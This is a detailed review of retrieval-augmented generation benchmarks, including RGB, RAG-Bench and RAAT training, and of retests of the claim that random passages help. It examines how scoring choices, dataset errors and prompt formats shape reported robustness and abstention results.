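ChatGPT abstained almost five times as often in English as in Chinese when scored by the fixed phrase, but the two rates were less than two points apart when scored by the judge. Most of the apparent gap was therefore a difference in wording, because ChatGPT declined about as often in Chinese but rarely used the sentence it had been given. The ranking of models also depends on the scoring method. In English, Qwen ranks first by phrase and third by judge, while ChatGLM2-6B moves from fourth to second.

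The phrase score is still useful for software that looks for a particular sentence, for example to trigger another search, though Chen and colleagues point out that these models were too erratic for that. The judge's score is a better measure of whether a model recognizes missing evidence. However, the judge was ChatGPT, which also graded its own responses, and the paper reports no comparison with human graders.

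Even by the judge's count, every model declined less than half the time. Some of those failures came from errors in the dataset. In January 2024, a user of the benchmark reported that a model given only negative documents had correctly stated what Elon Musk paid for Twitter (alvelvis, 2024, *Some issues trying Rejection Rate*). The answer key was "44 billion", but two of these documents contained "$44bn", which the string match had missed. A reply on behalf of the project confirmed the mistake. Another user reported a very large number of such cases, and a comment described one in which a document gave a death toll of twelve in Chinese characters while the key used digits. In all of these cases, a model that read its documents correctly would lose a point for not abstaining.

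As a workaround, alvelvis replaced each question's documents with documents from other questions. This removes most of the hidden answers, but it also replaces on-topic distractors with largely random passages, which probably makes it much easier to notice that the answer is missing.

In March 2024 the RGB team released corrected versions of the base questions in both languages, removing wrongly sorted documents, adding some positive ones and fixing some answers. The sets for combining facts and for false documents have no corrected version. The scores in the 2023 paper predate the correction, so its abstention rates are too low by an unknown amount, and its scores aren't strictly comparable with newer ones on the corrected files.

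### Questions with two answers

For the integration test, Chen and colleagues rewrote base questions so that the answer had several parts. "Who won the MVP of Super Bowl 2023?" became a question about the winners in 2022 and 2023. Without negative documents, the best model scored 60% in English and 67% in Chinese. ChatGPT's English score fell from 55% without negative documents to 34% at a noise ratio of 0.4.

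Some drop from the single-answer scores is inevitable because the model has to get every part right. When two parts share five documents, one has three and the other has two, so they resemble ordinary questions at noise ratios of 0.4 and 0.6, where ChatGPT scored 94% and 90%. If it handled the parts independently, it would get both right about 85% of the time (0.94 × 0.90). It actually scored 55%, which suggests that combining the parts caused additional errors.

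ChatGLM2-6B's errors fit this. In 28% of its wrong responses, it gave one answer for both parts of the question, such as putting France and Germany in the same World Cup group. In another 28% it ignored one part entirely, and in 6% it matched an answer to the wrong part, such as giving the 2022 winner of the Oscar for best picture as the 2023 winner. The remaining 38% were the same kinds of errors as in the noise test.

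Chen and colleagues also concluded that complex questions are more vulnerable to noise, because accuracy fell significantly at a noise ratio of 0.4, compared with 0.8 for simple questions. But both declines may occur just because an answer, or part of it, no longer has a second document supporting it. At 0.4, only three positive documents remain for a two-part question, so at least one part normally depends on a single document. A simple question is left with a single positive document at 0.8.

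### False documents about known facts

The counterfactual test requires questions that models can already answer, so recent news was unsuitable. Chen and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to turn base questions into similar ones that it could already answer. For example, it turned a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in medicine into one about the 2021 prize in literature, which Abdulrazak Gurnah won. The researchers verified the answers, retrieved documents, and changed the answer in them by hand.

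To be included, a model had to answer more than 70% of the questions closed-book. Only ChatGPT, in both languages, and Qwen-7B-Chat, in Chinese, qualified. ChatGPT's inclusion isn't surprising, since it was used to choose the questions.

| Model and language | Correct closed-book (%) | Correct with false documents (%) | Errors detected, fixed phrase (%) | Errors detected, judge (%) | Correction rate (%) |
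|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 89 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 57.14 |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 33.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 77 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 25.00 |

The correction rate is the share of detected errors for which the model went on to give the true answer. The paper doesn't print the counts, but each language has 100 questions, and the rates fit the judge's detections exactly: 4 of 7 for ChatGPT in English (57.14%), 1 of 3 for ChatGPT in Chinese and 1 of 4 for Qwen. The detections by fixed phrase (8, 1 and 5) can't produce these percentages. If that inference is right, one more corrected answer would have doubled ChatGPT's Chinese rate, and none of the three figures supports any conclusion about how well models correct errors.

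The fall from 89% to 9% is much firmer evidence. ChatGPT had the right answer to most of these questions and had been warned about factual errors, but it still usually repeated the document's answer. It also seems to have given some correct answers without pointing out the document's error. If the same scoring applies to both columns, it pointed out the error in only 4 of its 9 correct answers in English and 1 of 17 in Chinese.

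Chen and colleagues note that RAG isn't designed to correct errors in documents, since it assumes that the model lacks the knowledge and relies on the documents for it. They include the counterfactual test because false news is common online. In FaithEval's counterfactual task, by contrast, the correct answer is the one the document supports, even when it is false.

A newer model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini from 2024, did much better when Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) ran RGB on it in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*. It answered 96% of the English questions correctly closed-book and 71% with the false documents. The paper also reports that the model detected 77% of the errors and corrected all of those, which would put its accuracy with the false documents at 77% or more. The published figures are therefore inconsistent, perhaps because a judge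 scored the corrections while a string match scored the accuracy.

Other results from Amamou and colleagues suggest that the 71% is fragile. They also tested GraphRAG, which turns documents into a network of entities and relations before the model answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the false documents fell to 11% with the RGB instruction adapted to this format, and to zero with a prompt that asked it to work only from the supplied material. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues had changed only the answers, as in the name-swapping studies, so the rest of each document could still reveal the edit. A network of extracted facts would lose many of those clues.

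### News that models have since learned

Chen and colleagues published no closed-book scores for the base questions. In 2023 they could reasonably assume the news was too recent for the models to know. But their example questions concern the 2022 World Cup, the February 2023 Super Bowl and the name of Apple's headset, and any model trained in the past two years has probably seen the answers many times.

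*Astute RAG* (2024), which proposes a method for combining retrieved text with a model's own knowledge, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the corrected English questions with five negative documents each. The model scored over 50 points higher without any documents, so it must already have known more than half of the answers.

The prompts in that experiment held the same kind of documents as RGB's abstention test, but *Astute RAG* counts the true answer as correct even though no document contains it, while RGB accepts only a refusal. Part of the 50-point loss may therefore have come from refusals that RGB would have counted as correct. A model that knows the news and answers correctly from memory now fails RGB's abstention test for a reason that has little to do with being misled by the documents.

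In the noise test, by contrast, stored knowledge raises the scores. Amamou and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy stayed about the same as noise increased. On questions with several parts, it scored 82% without noise and 80% at a noise ratio of 0.4. They credit the model's stored knowledge, which is plausible, but better reading of the passages would produce the same result, and they give no closed-book score for these questions. The model's abstention rate remained low, reaching 42.66% in the best set-up, which used GraphRAG with a prompt restricting the model to the documents.

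That study appeared in March 2026, yet the only other model in it was GPT-3.5, and most of the GPT-3.5 baseline figures match the 2023 paper exactly, so they were probably copied from it. RGB scores for models released in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Any new scores would need closed-book scores alongside them to show whether retrieval helped. *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (2024) gives an example from MedRGB, a medical benchmark with four test scenarios of its own. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the questions from one medical exam set correctly without retrieved documents, but only 83.7% with five.

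Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, propose a more thorough remedy. They argue that even obscure facts eventually enter training data, and that RGB's fixed refusal favours models that follow instructions well. In their benchmark, language models write documents around a fact but leave a placeholder for its value. A program then fills the placeholder with several plausible values in turn, and the score is the average over these versions. A model that answers from memory will be wrong on most of them.

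This isolates reading, but whenever the model knows the real value, the altered document is a counterfactual passage and the answer key is false. The test then measures context faithfulness instead of noise robustness. The scoring can also penalize models that read the passage correctly. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4 models often shortened a full date to the month and year, while some smaller models scored better by copying the text word for word.

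The alternative is to keep using fresh news. *DeclineCraft* (2026) builds its unanswerable questions from web pages published after a cut-off date. Without retrieval, the open model GPT-OSS 120B still scored 19.8% on them, although its published knowledge cut-off predates all of the pages. Models can evidently guess some answers without having seen the pages.

### Abstention in newer models

*DeclineCraft* also has results for more recent models. GPT-5 mini correctly abstained on 43.0% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval, 70.3% after a single search, and 52.7% when it could search repeatedly. GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B also abstained less with repeated searches than with one. More searching presumably retrieves more on-topic text, which the models may mistake for evidence.

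Some responses neither abstain nor answer, but wrongly insist that an event never happened. Without retrieval, 32.4% of responses to the unanswerable questions denied the premise, and 13.8% still did so after a single search. RGB's phrase match would count such a response as a failure to abstain, while a judge might or might not.

Larger and newer models don't reliably abstain more. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, mostly from 2025, on queries from real company systems. On 227 items whose documents lacked the necessary information, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer 42.7% of the time, and one version of Qwen3 declined only 6.6% of the time. When documents contradicted each other, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, pointed out the conflict in 44.3% of cases. The prompts contained long lists of format and style requirements, and about 30% of the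 items with missing information had no explicit rules for handling gaps or conflicts. Such rules were associated with better conflict recognition in all 13 models, but with significantly better abstention in only two.

Setiawan's three models have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, yet with an explicit instruction to abstain they answered at most 3% of the questions whose evidence was missing. Size can't explain why they outperformed Claude Opus 4.5, but their task was much simpler. The questions were short and factual, and every response had to fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain", so the models couldn't lose points for how they worded a refusal. RGB's low abstention rates may be due as much to its free-text format as to the weakness of the 2023 models.

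Setiawan also tested missing and false evidence on the same questions, which RGB doesn't do. When one of the five passages had a false answer swapped in and the other four were distractors, the models answered 41.6% of the time despite the instruction to abstain, and 63% of those answers repeated the false one. The answer rate fell to 13.3% when the model also answered without the passages and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This method also discarded many correct answers on questions with good evidence, because a small model's memory is often wrong when it conflicts with the passages.

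## RAG-Bench: one correct passage plus one bad one

RAG-Bench keeps the gold passage in the prompt and adds one bad passage, so a lower score can't come from losing evidence. In RGB's noise test, by contrast, each added distractor replaces a document that contains the answer. Fang and colleagues built RAG-Bench in 2024 to compare three kinds of bad passage and to test RAAT, a training method meant to make models robust to all three.

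RAG-Bench is easy to confuse with *RAGBench* (2024), a large collection of real RAG examples for training and testing automatic graders. RAGBench's labels record, for example, how much of the retrieved text a response uses and whether that text supports the response. RAG-Bench instead compares the models that write the answers.

### Building the items

Fang and colleagues started with three sets of short factual questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ. They retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each question and kept only the questions for which at least two passages contained the answer. This left 9,900 of the 16,955 test questions, from which they took 1,000 per set, or 3,000 in total.

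Each question has a gold passage and three possible companions:

- **A random passage**, taken from the search results for a different question.
- **An on-topic distractor**, the best match among the question's own search results, leaving out the gold passage.
- **A counterfactual passage**, made by replacing the answer in one of the question's gold passages with a wrong one.

A model answers every question once with the gold passage alone, then three more times, each with a different bad passage added. The rule about two gold passages presumably exists so that one can stay intact while the other is altered to make the false version.

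That rule also favours facts that Wikipedia states more than once. Models are more likely to have memorised these facts, and so more likely to answer correctly despite a false passage.

### The 2024 scores

The table shows strict exact-match scores, in percent, for models with no extra training on the task. All of these models are now of historical interest only.

| Model | Gold alone | With random | With on-topic | With counterfactual |
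|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 51.80 | 42.87 | 39.73 | 38.37 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 55.00 | 49.47 | 47.97 | 47.17 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 56.56 | 55.13 | 51.33 | 48.27 |
| Qwen-7B | 47.07 | 46.06 | 40.50 | 36.90 |
| Qwen-14B | 51.43 | 51.20 | 46.16 | 41.30 |
| ChatGPT | 60.50 | 60.30 | 56.89 | 54.64 |

Every model scored lowest with the counterfactual passage and highest with the gold passage alone. Adding a random passage lowered LLaMA2-7B's score by almost nine points but barely changed ChatGPT's. None of the six models improved when given a random passage, although other researchers claimed in the same year that random passages can help.

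Fang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but their results support this better for useless passages than for counterfactual ones. An on-topic distractor lowered LLaMA2-7B's score by 12.1 points and LLaMA2-70B's by only 5.2. The counterfactual passage lowered the 70B model's score by 8.3 points, slightly more than the 13B model's 7.8, and both Qwen models' scores by about 10. Ignoring a useless passage and choosing between two contradictory ones seem to be different skills.

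### How RAAT works

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen because it does badly on them. Retrieval-augmented Adaptive Adversarial Training (RAAT) applies this to the four versions of each question.

1. The model reads all four versions, and the program calculates a loss for each. The loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. For an answer *y* of *n* tokens and a prompt *x*, it is

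   L = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

2. The program picks the largest of the four losses, L_max, so the version that the model handles worst drives the update.
3. It adds a penalty for the gap between the largest and smallest losses, to keep the model from specializing in one kind of noise:

   L_ada = L_max + 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)²

4. A small extra layer tries to tell which of the four versions the model has read. Its error is the classification loss, L_cls.
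5. The program combines the two parts and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total:

   L_RAAT = 2 × L_ada + L_cls

Suppose one question has these invented losses: 0.40 with the gold passage alone, 0.50 with a random passage, 0.90 with an on-topic distractor and 1.20 with a counterfactual passage. If the answer were a single token, they would correspond to probabilities of 67%, 61%, 41% and 30%. The squared gap between the largest and smallest losses is (1.20 − 0.40)² = 0.64, so L_ada is 1.20 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 1.264. If the classification loss is 0.70, the total is 2 × 1.264 + 0.70 = 3.228.

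The update mainly makes the right answer more likely when the false passage is present. The random and on-topic versions affect the update only through the classifier, though one of them may have the largest loss on the next question. Over 9,000 updates, RAAT mostly chose the on-topic and counterfactual versions.

The penalty also shrinks if the model gets worse at the easiest version, because that narrows the gap. The small weight of 0.1 limits this effect. In the example, raising the smallest loss by 0.01 would lower the total by about 0.003, while cutting the largest loss by 0.01 would lower it by about 0.023.

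### How much RAAT adds

Fang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on 4,500 questions in several ways. One was RetRobust, an earlier method that pairs each training question with a top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage. They trained another comparison model on all four versions of every question, but without RAAT's selection, penalty or classifier. The scores again use strict exact match.

| Training | Gold alone | With random | With on-topic | With counterfactual | Average |
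|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passages only | 74.03 | 72.73 | 66.33 | 65.40 | 69.62 |
| RetRobust | 73.80 | 72.97 | 68.30 | 68.43 | 70.88 |
| All noise types | 80.17 | 81.20 | 78.33 | 79.23 | 79.73 |
| RAAT | 83.07 | 82.73 | 81.00 | 82.10 | 82.23 |

Training on all the noise types raised the average by about ten points over training on gold passages only, and RAAT added another 2.5 points. Some of the ten points may have little to do with noise, since using four versions of each question also meant four times as many training examples. Accuracy with the gold passage alone also rose by six points.

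RAAT improved scores in general but didn't really make the model more robust, in the sense of losing less when a bad passage is added. It raised the score by 2.9 points with the gold passage alone and by 1.5 to 2.9 points with a bad passage added. Adding a counterfactual passage lowered the RAAT model's score by 0.97 points and that of the model trained on all noise types by 0.94.

Removing the classifier lowered RAAT's average to 81.71, and removing the penalty lowered it to 81.57. Both versions still beat training on all noise types, so selecting the largest loss probably accounts for much of the gain. Fang and colleagues don't report results with both parts removed, which would have settled the question.

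### When the two passages contradict each other

Suppose a prompt contains both penicillin passages, one crediting Alexander Fleming and the other Joseph Lister. The answer key is "Alexander Fleming", but the passages may not show which is right. A model that read perfectly but had no other information would then have to guess, and would be about half as accurate as it was with the gold passage alone.

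All the models did much better than that. LLaMA2-7B kept 74% of its gold-only score without extra training, ChatGPT kept 90%, and the RAAT model kept 99%. They must have drawn on something besides the two stated answers. The most likely sources are stored knowledge and traces of the substitution, such as surrounding details that still fit the original name. Fang and colleagues don't separate these, so what follows is an inference from their scores.

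If memory alone explained the RAAT result, the model would have to recognize the true answer to about 98% of the questions it could answer from the gold passage, assuming it guessed on the rest. That is a lot to expect of a model with seven billion parameters, even though recognizing one of two names is much easier than recalling a name unprompted. Training on 4,500 other questions is also unlikely to have taught the model the missing facts. The training could more easily have taught it what an edited passage looks like, or to rely on memory when passages disagree.

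One ablation result is consistent with this. For the RAAT version without the penalty, F1 was 86.87 with the gold passage alone and 87.02 with the counterfactual passage added. The difference is too small to show that false text helped, and exact match fell slightly, from 83.03 to 82.80. But the contradiction barely changed this model's scores, which would be surprising if it couldn't tell the passages apart. An altered passage also keeps most of its original text, so a model that discounts the swapped name might still benefit from the rest.

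Fang and colleagues also found that, after RAAT, the model's internal representations of prompts with a counterfactual passage formed a separate cluster, while those of the other three kinds of prompt lay close together. They take this as evidence that the model had learned to recognize noise. But the model could separate these prompts just by detecting that two passages give different answers, without identifying which is false.

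The order of the passages might be another cue. Fang and colleagues don't mention shuffling them, and a model trained with the gold passage always in the same place could learn to favour whichever passage is there. Order already affects models, although studies disagree on which position they favour. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, the first piece of evidence accounted for 69% of the measured influence on Llama 3.1 8B's summaries about people or things that share a name. But larger models favoured later evidence in ConflictBank, a large 2024 test, according to the summary in *MillStone* (2025). The same test found that models favour evidence that matches their memory, which supports the explanation from memory.

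### Evidence for memory and for traces

The most direct evidence about traces comes from *Why So Gullible?* (2023), which slightly predates RAG-Bench. Hong, Kim and colleagues trained a detector to spot passages in which a program had replaced the answer with another name of the same type. The detector judged each passage separately, so it couldn't compare them. When a quarter of the passages were altered, 96% of those it flagged were false, and it caught 65% of all the false ones. GPT-3.5, which received instructions but no such training, was right about only 32% of the passages it flagged.

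In 27.5% of the altered passages that Hong and colleagues checked, the new name clashed with the text around it, which made the swap easy to spot. In their example, Patrick Denham replaces Roy Raymond as the founder of Victoria's Secret, but the founder's wife is still called Gaye Raymond. The detector caught far more than 27.5% of the altered passages, so it must also have used subtler signs or information stored in the underlying model.

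Hong and colleagues argue that the detector hadn't learned a shortcut, because it also helped on TriviaQA after training only on Natural Questions. However, the same program made the swaps in both datasets, so any traces it left would appear in both. When they had GPT models write false passages instead, they found that a detector had to train on both kinds of false passage to detect both. A detector that had learned to check facts shouldn't need that, so it seems more likely that the detector learns the traces left by each method of making false passages.

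Later work tested models on better-written false evidence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* generated opposing evidence for its misinformation items, often in the style of real research abstracts and their citations. GPT-5 chose the right conclusion 61.5% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%. These models are far stronger than the ChatGPT of 2024, which kept 90% of its accuracy on RAG-Bench. The comparison is loose, because many of the newer items also concern scientific claims that a model is less likely to have stored. But if models depend on memory and traces, better-written evidence and less familiar claims would both make the choice harder.

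As in the earlier conflict tests, a model's memory sometimes overrides the passages even when none of them gives the correct answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced a value with a false one in every retrieved passage, so the true value could come only from the model's memory. One response correctly dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037 but cited passages that said 1866. Another repeated its passages' false claim that the first iPhone came out in 1967.

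None of these studies tests the RAG-Bench result directly. A simple test would be to write questions about events after a model's training, find two correct passages for each, and alter one. The model couldn't answer from memory, so with the passages in random order, accuracy clearly above 50% would have to come from traces of the alteration.

### Prompts without a gold passage

Every RAG-Bench prompt contains the answer, so a model never has a reason to abstain. The benchmark doesn't test what a model does when the search returns only an on-topic distractor, or only the Lister passage. It also leaves out prompts with several bad passages, and its filter removes the questions on which the search did worst.

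RAAT has the same gap. All four versions of a training question contain the answer, and the loss always rewards giving it. A model could learn from this that the answer is always somewhere in the prompt, which is a bad assumption for a system whose searches often fail. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) makes the related criticism that robustness training often treats useless and partly useful passages as a single problem, although a model should perhaps abstain when given the first kind and extract what it can from the second.

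*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) shows how much the missing cases can matter. It scores a method by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as zero. A version of Qwen3.5 that answered only from its context scored 71.1 when the context was clean and −66.7 when it led to the wrong person or thing. A method that consulted the model's memory first scored 40.1 on clean contexts and −8.4 on misleading ones. Because the ranking reversed between the two kinds of context, a benchmark that always includes good evidence can't show which method is safer to use.

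### RAAT on newer models

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, retested RAAT under more ordinary conditions. They gave each model the top five search results, whether or not any contained the answer, and averaged strict exact-match scores over four question sets.

| Training | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 34.78 |
| Top search result | 41.66 | 49.15 |
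| Any one search result, picked at random | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Passage from another question's search | 39.82 | 45.87 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 |
| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 |

IRM also penalizes uneven performance, using the variance of the losses across different kinds of retrieved text. It was clearly the best method for Llama 2. For Llama 3, training on the top search result did better, and RAAT did worse than training on passages from unrelated searches. Ding and colleagues conclude that complicated robustness training matters less as models improve, and that its extra constraints may even hinder them.

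The results for IRM fit that conclusion. RAAT is a weaker example, because it had no advantage over the simple methods even on Llama 2, the family for which Fang and colleagues developed it. The likelier reason is that RAAT's training prompts always contained a gold passage, while some of the prompts in this test did not. The averages are also a little uncertain, since one of the four equally weighted sets has only 278 questions.

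The large gain over untrained Llama 2 shouldn't count as robustness either. That model scored zero on exact match on the set of 278 questions, but its F1 was 13.08, so its answers often shared words with the reference answers. It was probably writing full sentences, which strict exact match rejects, and any of these training methods would have taught it to give shorter answers.

Ding and colleagues also report that models with up to three billion parameters learn more from gold passages, while larger models learn more from randomly chosen search results. But on both question sets they tried, Llama-3-70B scored higher on strict exact match after training on gold passages.

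### Can fine-tuning teach a model to filter?

Mixing good and bad passages is still a common way to train models. *OpenDecoder* (2026), for example, keeps the top five search results, replaces the others with lower-ranked and unrelated passages, and can shuffle the list so the model doesn't rely on position.

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning is badly suited to the job. Their argument is about attention, which scores every token in the prompt to decide how much the model draws on it. Fine-tuning adds an adjustment to each score:

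new score = *x*ᵢᵀ*Wx*ⱼ + *x*ᵢᵀ*ΔWx*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ represent two tokens, *W* comes from the original model, and *ΔW* is the change from fine-tuning. To filter noise, the adjustment must greatly lower the scores of useless tokens. But to preserve how the model weighs the useful tokens against each other, it must be almost the same for all of them. If the weights may be off by a fraction ε, the adjustments for useful tokens can differ by at most about ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is only 0.05 for an error of 5%.

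This shows that filtering without disturbing the original pattern is hard, but a model might not need to keep that pattern. Liu and colleagues reply that one set of weights would then have to learn both filtering and reasoning, and would do both less well. They accept that separate attention heads could divide the two tasks, but doubt that fine-tuning can change a model that much without making it forget other things. Both replies are plausible but unproven.

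Their remedy passes the adjustment through a curve that is steep near zero and then flattens. With their setting of 3, adjustments of −0.5 and 0.5 become about −1.4 and 1.4, so useful and useless tokens move further apart. Adjustments of 1.5 and 2.5 become about 2.7 and 3.0, so two useful tokens stay close together. Very large adjustments are unchanged.

Liu and colleagues tested this on five question sets, with gold passages and three distractors in each prompt. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.2% without training, 72.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.2% with the best settings of the curve. Ordinary fine-tuning's gain was about ten times as large as the curve's further gain, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary fine-tuning is often ineffective. The curve also helped Qwen and Mistral models. The paper gives no scores without the distractors, so it is unclear how much of the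 gain from either method came from better filtering.

Putting the question before the passages, a simpler change that requires no training, also helped. Language models process text from left to right, so when the question comes last, they process the passages without having seen it. Putting the question first raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 46.7% to 52.4%, and GPT-4o's from 56.3% to 61.2%.

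## Whether random passages help: a 2024 finding and its 2026 retest

In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random passages to the prompt could raise accuracy by up to 35%, although random passages helped no model in RAG-Bench, published the same year. They suggested retrieving only three to five passages and filling the rest of the prompt with random text. In 2026, Mazuryk and colleagues got nearly the same numbers from the same set-up, but the benefit mostly disappeared when they changed the prompt and let the models finish their answers.

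The 35% is a relative gain. Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four retrieved passages and 25.3% after the researchers added 15 random ones, a rise of 6.6 percentage points.

### The original experiment

The main experiment used 10,000 items from Natural Questions and four small models: the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, MPT and Falcon, and Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion. Cuconasu and colleagues compressed each model to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. Every prompt gave the instruction, then the passages, then the question. The instruction set the five-token limit and told the model to reply "NO-RES" if none of the documents contained the answer. The researchers cut off each response after 15 tokens and used contains-answer scoring.

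The researchers combined the gold passage with up to 18 random Wikipedia passages. They placed the gold passage before all the random ones (far from the question), among them (mid), or after them, right next to the question (near). The table shows Llama 2's accuracy in percent.

| Random passages | Far | Mid | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.42 | 56.42 | 56.42 |
| 1 | 47.33 | – | 48.62 |
| 4 | 31.09 | 39.98 | 52.21 |
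| 8 | 31.06 | 37.34 | 56.09 |
| 14 | 35.27 | 33.72 | 58.59 |
| 18 | 34.66 | 29.82 | 55.88 |

Llama 2 improved only in the near layout. Adding one random passage lowered its score by almost eight points, and its best score, with 14, was only about two points higher than with none. Results varied among the other models. MPT's score rose from 21.5% to 29.3% in the near layout, Phi-2 did slightly better with one or two random passages and worse with four or more, and Falcon always did worse with them.

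Random text helped more consistently when the prompt contained real search results instead of a guaranteed gold passage. With four retrieved passages, adding Reddit posts raised Llama 2's score to 27.9%, more than Wikipedia passages did, and adding strings of random words raised it to 26.3%. Random words can't supply facts, so the gain had to come from a change in how the model processed the prompt or worded its answer.

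Cuconasu and colleagues tentatively suggested that random passages help by keeping attention entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its attention over the input tokens, from falling too low. They found that adding random passages to the gold one roughly tripled this entropy. Earlier research had linked very low entropy, where nearly all the attention falls on a few tokens, to degenerate output.

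This is weak evidence, as they acknowledged. A longer prompt gives a model more tokens to spread its attention over, so entropy is likely to rise somewhat whether or not that helps. On-topic distractors also lengthen the prompt, but they lowered accuracy.

### Repeating the experiment

Mazuryk and colleagues first reran the experiment on Llama 2 and MPT with the same set-up. In the near layout, Llama 2 scored 56.5% with the gold passage alone and 58.7% with 14 random passages added. A single on-topic distractor in the same position cut its score to 42.8%. MPT gained more from random text, rising from 18.1% to 26.8% with six passages. However, its gold-only score is 21.7% in the retest's distractor results, although the prompts should be identical, so the true gain may be smaller. The improvement with real search results also reappeared.

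Mazuryk and colleagues then looked for the cause, starting with the compression. At 16 bits per parameter, MPT still gained about ten points from six random passages. Llama 2 didn't gain, scoring 60.9% with the gold passage alone, 41.0% with four random passages added and 53.6% with 14. They conclude that the effect persists at higher precision, but their figures support this only for MPT.

In a second set of 16-bit results, Llama 2 scores 61.0% with 14 random passages, about the same as with none. This differs from the first set by more than seven points, possibly because the software changed between the experiments, though the paper describes the effect of that change as negligible. Either way, Llama 2's small benefit disappeared without compression, even with the original prompt.

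Newer models mostly didn't show the effect either. With the original prompt and 14 random passages, Mistral 7B fell from 75.9% to 72.4%, Falcon3 7B from 71.3% to 68.6%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 59.6% to 52.3%. Llama 3 8B was the exception, scoring 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages, by far the largest benefit in either study.

### Why Llama 3 scored 14.6%

Mazuryk and colleagues found the explanation in Llama 3's responses, 73.6% of which consisted of placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Of these placeholder responses, 98.5% were wrong. For a question about the number of death row inmates in the United States, the gold passage contained the figure 2,718, but the model responded with a blank line to fill in, the document's number, and the start of another request to extract the answer.

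The original prompt was plain text, without the markers that a chat model expects around a user's message. A model given plain text tends to continue it, and a blank form is a plausible continuation of that instruction. Fourteen random passages added about 1,400 words between the instruction and the end of the prompt, which may have made the model less likely to echo the instruction. The retest didn't check that explanation, but it fixed the set-up in stages. The table shows accuracy in percent, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

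| Set-up | Llama 2, gold alone | Llama 2, 14 random added | Llama 3, gold alone | Llama 3, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 60.91 | 61.03 | 14.62 | 67.93 |
| Chat format | 9.10 | 22.87 | 67.53 | 35.15 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.67 | 68.93 | 77.74 | 80.77 |
| New instruction | 81.31 | 78.93 | 87.03 | 85.08 |

With the chat format, Llama 3 scored far better on the gold passage alone, but adding random passages now halved its accuracy. The models had started to reply in sentences, and the 15-token limit often cut them off before the answer. One response ended at "The answer can be found in Document [20971079](Title: Georgia". Truncated responses made up 46.0% of Llama 3's errors with the gold passage alone and 73.6% with 14 random passages. The apparent harm from random passages in this row is therefore no more reliable than the apparent benefit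 in the row above.

Raising the limit to 100 tokens removed most of the truncation. Random passages then seemed to help again, by 3 points for Llama 3 and 14 for Llama 2. The remaining problem for Llama 2 was the option to abstain. With only the gold passage in the prompt, 51.7% of its wrong responses contained "NO-RES", even though that passage contained the answer.

Some of these responses also contained an attempt at an answer. Asked about the woman behind the song "The Yellow Rose of Texas", a model replied "Emily Morgan" and then "NO-RES". The gold passage gives Emily Morgan as another name for Emily D. West, but the answer key listed only Emily D. West, so the response was marked wrong.

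The new instruction dropped both the five-token request and the option to abstain. Accuracy rose in every condition, and the benefit of random passages disappeared. With 14 random passages, accuracy fell by 2.0 points for Llama 3, 2.4 for Llama 2, 2.6 for Falcon3, 1.3 for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen2.5. Because both parts of the instruction changed at once, the experiment can't show how much each mattered.

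An earlier result also suggests that the 2024 baseline was too low. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model a different prompt. It scored 80.9% with gold passages alone on a slightly different version of Natural Questions, compared with 56.4% in the original experiment. Random text could therefore have raised the original score substantially just by changing how the model responded.

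This also makes the entropy explanation largely unnecessary. If spreading attention more widely helped a model find the answer, the benefit should have remained with a clearer prompt and a longer output limit. Mazuryk and colleagues didn't measure entropy, so they haven't ruled out an effect on attention, but their error counts explain the pattern much more directly.

### What the retest didn't settle

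Mazuryk and colleagues found one exception when they tried a second instruction, which asked for a short answer based on the context and told the model to reply "Unsure about answer" if it wasn't sure. With this wording, Qwen2.5's score rose from 76.1% with the gold passage alone to 78.4% with 14 random passages added, while the other four models lost between 0.5 and 5 points.

The second instruction again allowed models to abstain, and Qwen2.5 may have done so less often when prompts were longer. The paper breaks down errors only for Llama 2 and Llama 3, so this is untested. Qwen2.5 scored about 11 points lower with the second instruction than with the first, and adding random passages raised its score by only two points.

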